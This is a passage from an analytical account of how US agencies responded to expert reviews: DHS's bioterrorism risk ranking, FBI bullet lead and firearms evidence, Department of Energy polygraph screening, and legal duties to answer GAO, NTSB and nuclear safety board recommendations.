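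DHS objected that terrorists could always choose the most damaging attack only if they knew which one it was. Even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict an attack's consequences. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would achieve, and DHS had none. Terrorists may also have aims that are hard to quantify.

The panel accepted that its approach would give a "conservative" estimate of risk, one likely to be too high. That is reasonable if a government wants to know how bad things could get, but it can mislead a government choosing between defences. If terrorists switch only half the time, protecting A saves 35 lives, but the defence has a value of zero in a model where they always switch. Neither side had good evidence about how often terrorists notice a defence and change their plans. The sensible course was probably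 to run both kinds of model and see which defences did well in each. Parnell and colleagues themselves recommended using several credible models.

Parnell and colleagues also argued, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities makes every threat look insignificant, and that such an analysis would have dismissed the September 2001 attacks beforehand. But each path has a tiny probability because the tree divides the possibilities so finely, and adding the paths' probabilities together restores the total. The attacks are a good reason to doubt the probabilities that experts supply, though not the method of multiplying them.

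### The mathematical errors

The clearest mistake concerned repeated attacks. DHS needed to know the average number of attacks a group would carry out before somebody stopped it. If each attack after the first has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the series ends at the first failure, the correct average is 1/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, the average is 10 attacks, but DHS's printed formula gave 1.25. When the panel pointed this out, DHS's contractor supplied a new formula, which gave 91.

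The panel used 0.9 only as an illustration, and the mistake matters much less at lower values. With *p* at 0.5, the correct answer is 2 and the printed formula gives 1.22. DHS admitted the error and corrected it for the 2008 assessment, but called it typographical and said it hadn't affected the results. DHS had published only each agent's share of the total risk, so a mistake that multiplied every agent's risk by the same amount would cancel out, but a multiplier that varied between agents would have changed their shares.

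The panel also thought DHS had drawn probabilities incorrectly at forks with more than two branches. The probabilities at a fork must add up to 1, and experts' separate estimates for each branch may not. DHS replied that it had turned each such fork into a series of two-way choices. With three branches, the first gets probability *a*, the second gets a share *b* of what remains, or (1 − *a*)*b*, and the third gets (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the three always add up to 1. This method is sound, and DHS said it had explained it to Parnell and Brown in 2007 and that they had raised no further questions. The panel still kept the criticism in its published chapter.

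DHS found only one other possible error in the draft, a technical question about random sampling, and defended its approach by citing the same statistical paper the panel had used. The panel proved one error in the printed formulas, but its published evidence doesn't establish its claim that mistakes had corrupted the results. DHS's defence, however, relied on appendices that the public can't see.

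DHS added that the experts who reviewed the panel's report before publication couldn't see the secret assessment either. This made peer review a much weaker safeguard than usual, because the reviewers could judge the panel's arguments but couldn't check whether it had described the method correctly.

### Shares without totals

The panel also objected to publishing shares at all. Suppose three agents have expected deaths of 600, 300 and 100, so their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If better medical care cuts all three figures by two thirds, 667 fewer people are expected to die. The shares don't change, so an official who saw only the shares would think nothing had improved.

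DHS said it had explained the calculation to the panel in August 2006, and it could show that Pollock had discussed it by email with DHS's support staff within days. But the explanation didn't supply the number the panel had complained was missing, which was the total by which DHS divided each agent's risk. Without that total, nobody could convert the shares back into expected deaths or check them against an independent estimate.

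DHS also defended the assessment by saying that its customers wanted relative figures. A White House official had told the panel that he was satisfied with relative rankings. In February 2007 Jay Cohen, DHS's under secretary for science, told it that both the White House and parts of DHS were interested in relative risk. A ranking may well be enough for deciding which agent to study first. But officials need absolute figures to decide whether a vaccine is worth its price, or whether biodefence deserves more money than flood control.

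DHS called removing the shares a "push of a button" change, which makes it more significant that the 2008 assessment still used them. Pollock had helped DHS develop an improved version of the calculation, so DHS understandably found it inconsistent that his panel then recommended against the whole approach.

### More detail than the data could support

The panel thought DHS had made its calculations needlessly complicated by asking experts for ranges. Suppose an expert thinks the probability of an event that would kill 1,000 people is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Expected deaths are then 100 or 300, which average to 200, and using the average probability of 0.2 gives the same answer. The panel showed that the averages were enough to calculate the overall distribution of deaths, so sampling from those ranges added nothing to it.

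DHS replied that it had included the ranges to show officials how uncertain the rankings were. With only averages, officials would have seen a ranked list and taken the order as settled. The panel claimed that nobody had used the extra information, but DHS said the first figure in the assessment's results chapter was built from it. The panel's algebra was right, but DHS had the better case for keeping the ranges, since the panel itself wanted DHS to tell decision-makers how uncertain the probabilities were.

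The panel and DHS had a similar dispute over a model of how contagious diseases spread. The panel said the model needed more information than doctors and epidemiologists had, and so produced an illusion of precision. DHS answered that the panel had reviewed the wrong model. In 2006 DHS had used this type of model for only six of the 28 agents, and the presentation that the panel criticised described plans for 2008.

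DHS also showed that passages in the draft closely matched, without credit, an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who was not on the panel. Lipsitch had missed the start of the presentation and wrote that he had "only an hour's exposure to the work". The lapse was embarrassing and supports DHS's complaint that the panel had barely examined the rest of the department's work on consequences, but it doesn't prove that the criticism was wrong. Parnell and colleagues repeated the criticism after the report came out, and DHS's assurance that its figures came from more than 2,800 articles doesn't show how well those articles covered the quantities the model needed.

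### The promise to adopt good advice

DHS sent its technical review to the National Academies before the report came out, but the panel kept its main conclusion. In October 2008 the department posted a short public statement, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), along with the technical review, 287 pages of supporting material and a three-page letter from Cohen listing technical concerns. DHS said it greatly valued the panel's work and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments.

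The statement did not identify which recommendations met these conditions, and left DHS to decide. In its technical review, DHS had already called four of the most important recommendations "substantially flawed", so it could have kept its promise while rejecting most of what the panel considered essential. If DHS had answered each recommendation in writing and given a date for those it accepted, outsiders could have checked whether it was keeping that promise.

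DHS did accept some of the advice. It said most of the panel's conclusions in both reports were practical and technically supported, and that it had budgeted for fiscal year 2009 work on models of terrorists' decisions. For the 2008 assessment, it had corrected the formula and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. But DHS had planned some of the economic work before the interim report appeared, and the panel had endorsed those plans, so not all of these changes resulted from the review.

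The panel had heard briefings on the plans for the 2008 version but had finished its work before DHS released it. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in that version would alter the panel's findings. They asked DHS to set up an independent panel of senior technical experts to guide the revisions and report on progress to government leaders.

### What later reviews found

In its appropriations act for 2008, Congress had already asked for a broader review of how DHS analysed risk. The resulting National Research Council report, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), came from a different panel and looked closely at six examples of the department's work. It still described the bioterrorism assessment as an event-tree model that needed a great deal of computing, and it described DHS's assessment of chemical terrorism and its combined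 assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the same way. The 2008 panel had advised against extending the method to other weapons until DHS had fixed it.

The new panel made a similar point about adaptation. DHS often calculated risk by multiplying the threat (how likely an attack is), the vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and the consequences. The National Research Council found this inadequate for terrorism because a change in one factor can affect the others. In the two-target example, protecting A makes it less vulnerable but increases the threat to B. The panel judged many of the department's models weak and "not on a trajectory to improve", although it considered the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Analysts can test a flood model against real floods, but bioterrorist attacks are too rare for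 such tests.

DHS did improve how it produced its assessments. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), DHS had consulted other agencies on the 2006 assessment only as the need arose, and officials at Health and Human Services said they saw it only after DHS had drafted it. DHS later set up working groups where experts from several agencies examined the results and commented on drafts, and another where intelligence specialists reviewed the threat data. DHS officials attributed the improvement partly to requests from the other agencies. The arrangements still had no written procedures, so they depended on personal relationships between officials.

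Because the assessments are restricted, outsiders can't tell whether later versions allowed for terrorists who adapt. An assessment labelled an "event tree" could still do so, since DHS could have used a separate model of terrorists' decisions to supply the probabilities. Outsiders also can't tell whether experts gave new probabilities after defences changed, or whether correcting the faults changed any agent's rank. The 2008 panel's advice may therefore have had almost no effect, or more than the public record suggests.

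### Whether planners used the rankings

Auditors with access to classified material could at least find out who used the assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the public version of a classified report, examined 12 plans for responding to attacks with such weapons. DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments since 2004, but these had directly informed only two of the plans. For another seven, officials said they had used the assessments as background but could not document it. Officials had not used them for the other three, and for two of those they told GAO they didn't know the assessments existed.

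GAO examined how the assessments were used, not their quality, and some of the planners who used them considered them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions. Still, the findings fit the 2008 panel's complaint that DHS had built a ranking without enough thought about the decisions it was meant to support. They also suggest that flaws in the method harmed response plans less than the panel might have feared, because few planners relied on the assessments.

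GAO recommended written guidance on when and how officials should use the assessments, and DHS agreed. In April 2016 DHS officials told GAO that they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they developed new tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS hoped to use the new tools to estimate how much risk each of 102 programmes could remove and to find the best combination of them. These estimates depend heavily on whether terrorists switch targets when the government protects one, so the 2008 panel's main objection would matter even more for the new tools than for the original ranking.

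## Forensic science and the polygraph, where findings threatened the agencies' own work

DHS could dispute its critics without reopening any earlier decision, because few planners relied on its ranking. If a crime laboratory accepts that a method is unproven, however, prosecutors may have to tell the people they convicted with it, and some of those people will ask for new trials. An agency that screens its staff with lie detectors makes the test less useful by admitting its weaknesses, because the test deters spies only while they believe it works.

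Four reviews between 2002 and 2016 produced findings that threatened US agencies' own work. The FBI gave up one test, which matched bullets by the chemistry of their lead. The Justice Department continued to defend the comparison of marks on bullets, and the Department of Energy kept a smaller version of its polygraph programme.

### Matching bullets by their lead

If police find a bullet but no gun, or the bullet is too mangled to show marks from the barrel, examiners can't compare it with test shots. From the 1960s, investigators could instead compare its lead with the lead in a suspect's cartridges. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) describes the FBI's method. An examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements, including antimony, copper and arsenic. If two bullets were statistically indistinguishable on all seven, the examiner would testify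 that they probably came from the same source.

In 2002 the FBI asked for an outside review of the chemistry, the statistics and what examiners could properly tell a jury. The panel looked for evidence to support each step from the measurement to the testimony. It approved the chemistry and considered the FBI's instrument the best available, but called for much better quality control.

The statistics were worse. The FBI's written procedure used "chaining", which compares each bullet with the next and groups those that match. Suppose three bullets contain 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76 per cent antimony, and each measurement has a margin of 0.02 either way. The first bullet's range overlaps the second's, and the second's overlaps the third's, so chaining groups all three even though the first and third don't match. FBI staff seemed to have replaced chaining with an unwritten method that compared bullets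 in pairs, and they claimed it gave one false match in 2,500. The panel recommended replacing both methods with standard statistical tests and checking the results against the FBI's records of 71,000 bullets.

The biggest problem was interpreting a match. Manufacturers melt down old car batteries and add scrap at random times, so a batch of uniform lead can yield as few as 12,000 small bullets or as many as 35 million. A match to the largest batch is therefore nearly 3,000 times less specific than a match to the smallest, and examiners had no way to know how large a given batch was. One box of ammunition could contain bullets of 14 different compositions. Nobody outside the industry had data on where the bullets were sold.

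Even so, the National Research Council did not recommend ending the test. It thought examiners could testify that a match made a common origin more likely, as long as they explained how many other bullets might match and never tied a bullet to a particular box.

### How the FBI ended the test

On the day the report was released, the FBI emphasised the panel's approval of its instruments and stopped testing while it studied the recommendations. The laboratory developed and revalidated a new procedure, but in September 2005 it gave up the test permanently. The FBI (2007) said the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could definitively say how much a match meant. In 2005 the bureau had cited the tests' cost relative to their value as evidence, and it still firmly supported the underlying science, according to *Shooting holes in bullet analysis*, an article in the New Jersey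 Law Journal.

The FBI went further than the panel had asked, probably because the limits on testimony made examiners of little use to prosecutors. An examiner would have to volunteer that millions of other bullets might match. The courts also added pressure before the FBI made its final decision. *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) reported that a New Jersey appeals court had rejected the test and reversed a murder conviction, and that hundreds of other cases could follow.

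The FBI was much slower to deal with past cases. On the day the report came out, Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, praised the bureau for requesting the review and called for cases to be reopened (Scheck (2004), in *NACDL, Innocence Project call for reopening cases*). In 2005 the FBI notified about 300 agencies that had received positive matches, but it said it had not determined that any of the matches were wrong (Sniffen (2005), in *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests*). It would still supply witnesses for tests it had already done.

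The FBI did not announce until November 2007 that it would collect transcripts and review what its examiners had told juries. By then the Innocence Project, *The Washington Post* and CBS News had found questionable testimony on their own. The FBI laboratory had tested bullets in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them.

### A review of the whole field

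The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a study ordered by Congress, covered forensic science in general. For each method, the panel asked whether research had shown that examiners could reliably link evidence to one person or object, and concluded that only DNA analysis met that standard. It called for mandatory certification of examiners, mandatory accreditation of laboratories and enforceable standards. It also recommended that Congress create an independent national institute and help move crime laboratories out of police departments.

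These recommendations had no single recipient, because most crime laboratories belong to states, counties and cities, and Congress never created the proposed institute. In 2013 the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a national commission to advise on reform, and in 2014 NIST organised committees to write technical standards. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission expire in April 2017, but the standards committees continued.

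Courts used the report sooner than the laboratories did. In June 2009 the Supreme Court cited it in a ruling that defendants have the right to question the analysts whose reports prosecutors use against them. Defence lawyers could then confront those analysts with the panel's findings, even where the laboratory had changed nothing.

### Measuring an examiner's error rate

Examiners rely on judgement when they compare marks on two bullets, so the only direct way to measure how often they are wrong is to test them on samples whose source the researchers know. The researchers fire many guns, record which gun fired each bullet or cartridge case, and send examiners pairs to compare without showing them the record. For each pair, the examiner answers "same gun", "different guns" or "inconclusive".

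A study's design greatly affects its results. In many older studies, examiners received a set of bullets along with samples from all the guns that had fired them. Because every bullet matched one of the samples, an examiner could find the last few matches by elimination. In real cases, investigators may not have the gun that fired the bullet.

Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory in Iowa, avoided this problem in a 2014 study of 218 examiners, who made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly answered "different guns" 1,421 times, answered "inconclusive" 735 times and wrongly answered "same gun" 22 times. The false positive rate is 1.0 per cent (22 out of 2,178) if inconclusive answers count as acceptable, and 1.5 per cent (22 out of 1,443, or one in 66) if they are excluded.

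Neither figure is obviously the right one. An inconclusive answer doesn't implicate an innocent person. But examiners who know they are taking a test can keep their error rate low by calling every difficult pair inconclusive, then give firmer answers in real cases. A different sample of examiners might, by chance, have made 15 mistakes or 30, so the true error rate, excluding inconclusive answers, could plausibly be as high as one in 46.

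### The president's science advisers

That figure of one in 46 comes from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers appointed by the president. President Obama had asked the council what more science could do after the 2009 report (The White House, 2016). PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined six methods in detail and considered other people's evaluation of a seventh.

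PCAST considered a method valid only if studies had shown that different examiners could use it repeatedly and get the right answer at a known rate. For methods that depend on judgement, it required tests using samples whose sources were known, preferably by more than one independent group. Analysis of DNA from a single person passed easily. Fingerprint comparison also passed, though PCAST warned that errors were probably more common than jurors would expect. Bite-mark comparison failed, and PCAST saw little prospect of improving it. Firearms comparison did not pass because only the Ames study met the criteria.

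PCAST wanted scientists with no stake in the results to run more tests. It asked the attorney general to stop government witnesses from claiming more certainty than the studies supported, and asked judges to consider the studies when deciding whether to admit evidence.

The same month, Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on admitting evidence. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science plays a critical role in criminal justice, but it rejected many of PCAST's scientific claims and complained that the council had ignored relevant studies. PCAST asked for those studies. In its January 2017 addendum, which responded to this and other criticism, PCAST (2017) reported that the department had no further studies to offer. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys and 40,000 assistants,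 also told President Obama that it had substantial concerns about the report's logic.

### The Justice Department's objections

On 13 January 2021, a week before the administration changed, the Justice Department published a longer, unsigned rebuttal. It made three main objections.

The department rejected PCAST's claim that comparing forensic features belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. Firearms examiners do mostly look at patterns as a whole and decide whether they agree, without measuring anything. But the argument for testing examiners doesn't depend on whether they measure, because an examiner who says that two bullets came from the same gun is right or wrong, and researchers can count the mistakes. The FBI had itself sponsored a study of this kind on fingerprints, published in 2011, and PCAST relied on it.

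The department also argued that no scientific authority requires one particular design for validation studies, and that the law gives judges more flexibility. It had a point, because PCAST set aside a lot of research that didn't meet every criterion, and a judge could reasonably give an imperfect study some weight. But the department did not solve the problem of matching by elimination. Ten studies with that flaw are much less reassuring than they may seem, because they all tend to err in the same direction.

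Its strongest objection was that an average error rate from a study doesn't apply to a particular examiner in a particular case. Examiners differ in skill, and bullets differ in quality. Many laboratories also have a second examiner check each match, which should catch some mistakes. But the study participants are volunteers, who may be better than average, and they know they are being tested. So the true rate in casework could be higher or lower. That is a good reason to present the figure with caution, but it doesn't justify implying that the rate is close to zero.

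In February, the Innocence Project (2021) wrote to the department's new leaders to contest the statement. In June, the Union of Concerned Scientists formally asked the department to retract it (Democracy Forward, *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act*, 2021). The announcement is now in the department's web archive under a general notice that the information may be outdated, but that notice does not retract it.

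### What the courts did instead

The department published its rebuttal partly because courts were acting on PCAST's advice without the department's agreement. Its announcement, reprinted by HSToday, mentions that several courts had recently cited PCAST when limiting firearms examiners' testimony. In 2019, for instance, a judge in Washington, DC allowed an examiner to testify only that a particular gun could not be ruled out.

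The department had also begun to restrict what its own witnesses could say. Under its standard language for firearms testimony, examiners may identify a gun as the source of a bullet but may not claim absolute certainty or a zero error rate. These limits are close to part of what PCAST recommended, although the department never presented them as acceptance of that advice.

Refusal didn't stop the research either. The FBI worked with Ames Laboratory on a larger study of 173 examiners, and the researchers published the main results in 2023. Examiners wrongly matched about 0.7 per cent of the bullets from different guns and 0.9 per cent of the cartridge cases. Prosecutors cite these low rates, but examiners called about two thirds of the different-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive. Without those answers, the error rate for bullets is about 2 per cent. When a second examiner received the same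 pair of bullets from different guns, the two gave the same answer only about a third of the time. Much of that disagreement was over whether to rule the gun out or how strongly to lean, so it led to far fewer false matches than the figure suggests.

In June 2023 Maryland's highest court considered this study and others in the case of Kobina Abruquah, whom a jury had convicted of murder. It ruled four to three that the examiner should not have told the jury that the bullets came from Abruquah's gun. The court found that the evidence could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with his gun, but not an unqualified identification.

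Meanwhile, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence had spent several years on the question. It considered a separate rule against overstating forensic results, which the Justice Department opposed, but chose instead to tighten Rule 702, the general rule on experts. Since 1 December 2023, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee wrote in an accompanying note that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate, and that experts who use subjective methods should not claim certainty.

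The amendment leaves the decision to individual judges, who continue to disagree. In 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further than Maryland's court and ruled that prosecutors had not shown the usual method of firearms comparison to be scientifically valid. Most courts still admit such testimony, often with limits. Fingerprint comparison has stronger evidence behind it. In a study published in 2025, examiners made false identifications in about 0.2 per cent of comparisons between prints from different people, and one participant made most of these errors.

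### Looking for ten spies among 10,000 employees

Polygraph screening also makes errors, and the offence it looks for is so rare that even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and similar responses while someone answers questions. In 1999, after reports that China had stolen nuclear secrets, the Department of Energy began using it to screen employees at its weapons laboratories. In 2000 the department asked for a review of the evidence on polygraphs.

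The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) came out in October 2002. The panel judged validity by whether the polygraph could distinguish liars from truthful people under realistic conditions. The panel used 57 studies, most of them poor and nearly all about a specific incident such as a mock theft. It concluded that in such cases the polygraph does much better than chance but is far from perfect. Screening is harder because the questions are vague. An honest employee may not know whether a careless remark at dinner counts as revealing classified information.

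To illustrate the problem, the panel imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than the panel thought the polygraph could be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people, or about 200 for each spy caught. A more lenient setting would flag only 39 innocent people but miss eight of the spies.

Most of the people the polygraph flags are innocent because spies are rare. The sensitive setting flags 16 per cent of innocent people, and nearly everyone tested is innocent. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, a much larger share of those flagged would be guilty.

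| Group of 10,000 and setting | Guilty people caught | Guilty people missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per guilty person caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spies, sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| 10 spies, lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |
| 5,000 guilty suspects, sensitive | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.2 |

The National Research Council noted that several agencies, including the Department of Energy, seemed to use a lenient threshold, since few of their employees failed. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. If an agency used it anyway, the Council said, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. It also recommended research into better methods, much of it run by organisations with no commitment to the polygraph.

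### A smaller polygraph programme

In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed to keep its programme unchanged, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Laboratory staff objected, as did the two senior members of the Senate committee that oversaw the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Senator Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman, called the system an affront. That September the deputy secretary told Congress he had recommended cutting the number of employees covered from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

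The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) accepted many of the panel's concerns as "well taken" but argued that the polygraph was still useful. Other agencies had told the department that their tests exposed job applicants sent by foreign governments and led employees to admit passing on secrets.

These admissions are evidence that the polygraph has some use, but they don't show that it can detect lies. A guilty person who believes the machine works may confess whether or not it does. The National Research Council had accepted that screening might deter spies and prompt admissions, but warned that these benefits come from people's beliefs about the test. The agencies' evidence was also classified, and a list of successes leaves out the spies who passed.

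The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), ended routine polygraph tests that had no specific cause. The department could still test people if a security review raised concerns about foreign contacts, if another agency required it, or after a specific incident. It could also test employees at random, an idea it took from the panel's remark that random tests probably deter better than predictable ones. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

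Nearly everyone who commented on the 2005 proposal wanted the department to drop mandatory screening, and some wanted it to abandon the polygraph altogether. The department replied that it couldn't, because Congress had ordered it to run a polygraph programme. In the same law, Congress had also told the department to take the review into account, so it had required a response to the panel while ruling out the most obvious one. In August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still allowed the same kinds of test, including random ones.

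Other parts of the government have kept using the polygraph. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff to find out who had leaked information to the press, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026). If one of the 50 was the leaker, the test at the panel's sensitive setting would have an 80 per cent chance of catching that person and would also flag about eight innocent colleagues. That is a much better ratio than in the search for spies, but about nine in ten of those who failed would still be innocent.

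### Why the FBI gave up only one test

The four reviews were followed by quite different changes in practice.

| Review | One year later | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, October 2002 | Screening unchanged, cuts proposed | Routine screening ended, tests for cause and at random | Same rule |
| Bullet lead, February 2004 | Testing suspended | Test abandoned, past testimony under review | Test not resumed |
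| Forensic science, February 2009 | Little change | New commission and standards committees | Commission gone, committees still working |
| PCAST, September 2016 | Recommendations on evidence rejected | Formal rebuttal, but limits on claims of certainty | Stricter federal rule on experts, firearms testimony still common |

The National Research Council criticized polygraph screening more harshly than bullet lead analysis, yet the FBI abandoned the bullet test and the Department of Energy only cut back its polygraph screening. The severity of the criticism therefore doesn't explain the agencies' different responses. Who requested the reviews doesn't explain much either, since both agencies had requested theirs.

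The difficulty of giving up each method is a better explanation. The FBI used bullet lead evidence at fewer than 500 trials in more than twenty years, and police could usually look for other evidence. Firearms comparison is routine in laboratories across the country, and prosecutors depend on it in far more cases. If the Justice Department had fully accepted PCAST's findings on firearms, defence lawyers nationwide could have quoted that as an official admission.

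The remedies also differed. PCAST's main complaint about firearms was a shortage of good studies, so the department could keep using the method while the FBI helped to produce more. The FBI could fix its bullet statistics, but it couldn't learn from laboratory work how many similar bullets were on sale in a particular town. For that, it needed records that manufacturers either didn't have or wouldn't share.

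Courts could make it hard for the FBI to continue bullet lead analysis, because each conviction that relied on it was open to appeal. They have less influence over the polygraph. American courts mostly don't admit polygraph results, so judges rarely have to decide whether the test is accurate, and employees who fail a screening seldom get a chance to challenge the science. The Department of Energy faced pressure from senators and from weapons scientists whom the laboratories could not easily replace, but most people who take a government polygraph don't have that kind of support.

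## Duties to reply, conditions on money and repeat review

Few reviewers can count on a judge or a senator to take up their findings. Congress has given some reviewers more routine support by requiring certain agencies to answer their advice in writing. It has occasionally also withheld money until an agency submitted its work to a panel, or paid for a second panel to check how the agency responded to the first panel's advice.

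### Replying to GAO

When GAO makes a recommendation to the head of a federal agency, the U.S. Code requires that person to state in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. The statement must reach GAO and several congressional committees within 180 days of GAO's report. The agency must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its first request for money after those 180 days.

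This duty dates from 1970 and is fairly light. An agency head who refuses doesn't have to give reasons, and the provision sets no penalty for a late or empty reply.

The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) requires each agency to include a list of old recommendations, like the one from HHS, in its yearly budget request. If the agency has decided against a GAO recommendation, it must give a "detailed justification". If it has accepted one with clear budget implications, it must give a timetable where practicable. The act also extended the deadline for the first reply to GAO from 60 days to 180.

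The committees that receive these lists also set the agencies' budgets, so they could punish an agency for a poor excuse, but the act doesn't require them to. HHS's list for fiscal year 2025 was its seventh, and dozens of the recommendations on it were old enough to belong on all seven, so repeated reporting had not settled them. HHS also listed 26 recommendations that the auditors had closed that year without implementation, because the department disagreed with them or because they no longer applied.

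GAO's figures show no sign of a large effect either. Its four-year implementation rate fell between 2020 and 2024. But the pandemic disrupted agencies' work in those years, and the rate might have fallen further without the act.

### Replying after an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, derailments and other transport accidents, and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't order anyone to follow its advice, but under the U.S. Code, the secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days, with a timetable for any part the department will adopt and detailed reasons for any part it refuses. The board then puts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The secretary also reports to Congress every year on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished, and explains any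 missed deadlines.

Only the secretary of transportation has this duty. The board also advises the Coast Guard (part of Homeland Security), states, railways and manufacturers, which allows a rough comparison between recipients with and without the duty. The figures below come from NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Acceptable share |
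|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation (must reply) | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| Everyone else | 86 | 6 | 93% |

The department did worse than the recipients without the duty. With only six refusals in each group, chance may explain part of the gap, but the department also gets advice that is harder to carry out. After a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the board asked a county emergency agency to update its response plans, and the county did. But the board often asks the department for new regulations, which take far more work. The board can recommend what it likes, but *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, quotes Randy Babbitt, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explaining that any rule the FAA proposes needs a cost-benefit analysis and has to go through OMB.

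The 82 per cent also leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025 the board considered the department's response to 186 of those unacceptable. In 2025 the board closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration, which is part of the department, all as acceptable. That gave the agency a score of 100 per cent, but the board was dissatisfied with its response to another 38. By a journalism centre's count, reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the agency had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

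The board's own long-run success rate is higher, at almost 82 per cent. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported this figure when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations.

Featherston and colleagues counted 1,396 NTSB recommendations to the FAA alone since 2000. Nearly a quarter were either closed with the FAA's response judged unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. A 2016 recommendation, still open, would require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and similar flights. The board has repeated it five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

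The correspondence did at least show reporters why the FAA resisted. Letters on at least 29 of the recommendations where the board considered the FAA's response unacceptable mention cost-benefit analysis. Without written replies, outsiders might not have been able to tell an objection about cost from neglect.

### Replying to the nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. It can't give the department orders either, but the secretary of energy's duty to reply is the most demanding of the four. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

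1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. After the board publishes the final version, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and to describe what the department will do. The board can grant another 45 days.
3. If the secretary rejects anything, the board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which the department publishes with its reasons and sends to committees in both houses of Congress.
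4. The secretary has 90 days after publishing the final decision to send the board a plan for whatever the department accepted. A secretary who explains the delay to Congress gets another 45 days.
5. The department must carry out the plan within a year, or tell Congress why it needs longer and when it will finish.

If the secretary accepts a recommendation at once and nobody asks for extra time, the department should finish the work about 500 days after the board publishes its advice. The secretary can avoid this by reporting to the president and Congress that the work is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons. If the board thinks a danger is imminent or severe, the president decides instead of the secretary. Unlike most expert panels, the board also has a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to the department's facilities, staff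 and information.

The deadlines affect how staff work. If managers need the extra 45 days, the Department of Energy tells them to start drafting the letter to Congress at least 30 days before the original deadline.

Energy secretaries have accepted nearly all of the board's formal recommendations, at least in part. But the board sees the secretary's comments on a draft before it issues the final version, so it can soften or drop advice that the department would refuse. The acceptance rate could therefore be high even if the board had little influence. The U.S. Code also requires the board to report every year which safety improvements resulted from its work. That is a much better measure of influence than the acceptance rate, though the board, like GAO, has an interest in reporting good results.

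### Whether the duties cause adoption

| Duty | Who must reply | Deadline | On refusal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to GAO | Agency head | 180 days | No reasons required | 77% implemented within five years |
| 2019 budget list | Every agency | Each year | Detailed justification | No visible rise in GAO's rate |
| Reply to the NTSB | Transportation secretary | 90 days | Detailed reasons, made public | 82% of those closed in 2025 |
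| Reply to the nuclear safety board | Energy secretary | 45 days, then 90 for a plan | Second decision, with reasons sent to Congress | Nearly all accepted at least in part |

The figures in this table measure different things, and the bodies with stricter duties also give different advice, so the table does not show that a stricter duty leads to more adoption. The NTSB, for example, usually advises on a specific hazard that has just killed someone, when the recipient already knows that something is wrong.

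Suppose recipients adopt 90 per cent of narrow recommendations and 50 per cent of broad ones, whether or not they have to reply. A safety board whose advice is 80 per cent narrow would have an adoption rate of 82 per cent, and an auditor whose advice is half narrow would have a rate of 70 per cent. The safety board would be 12 points ahead even though the duty to reply had no effect.

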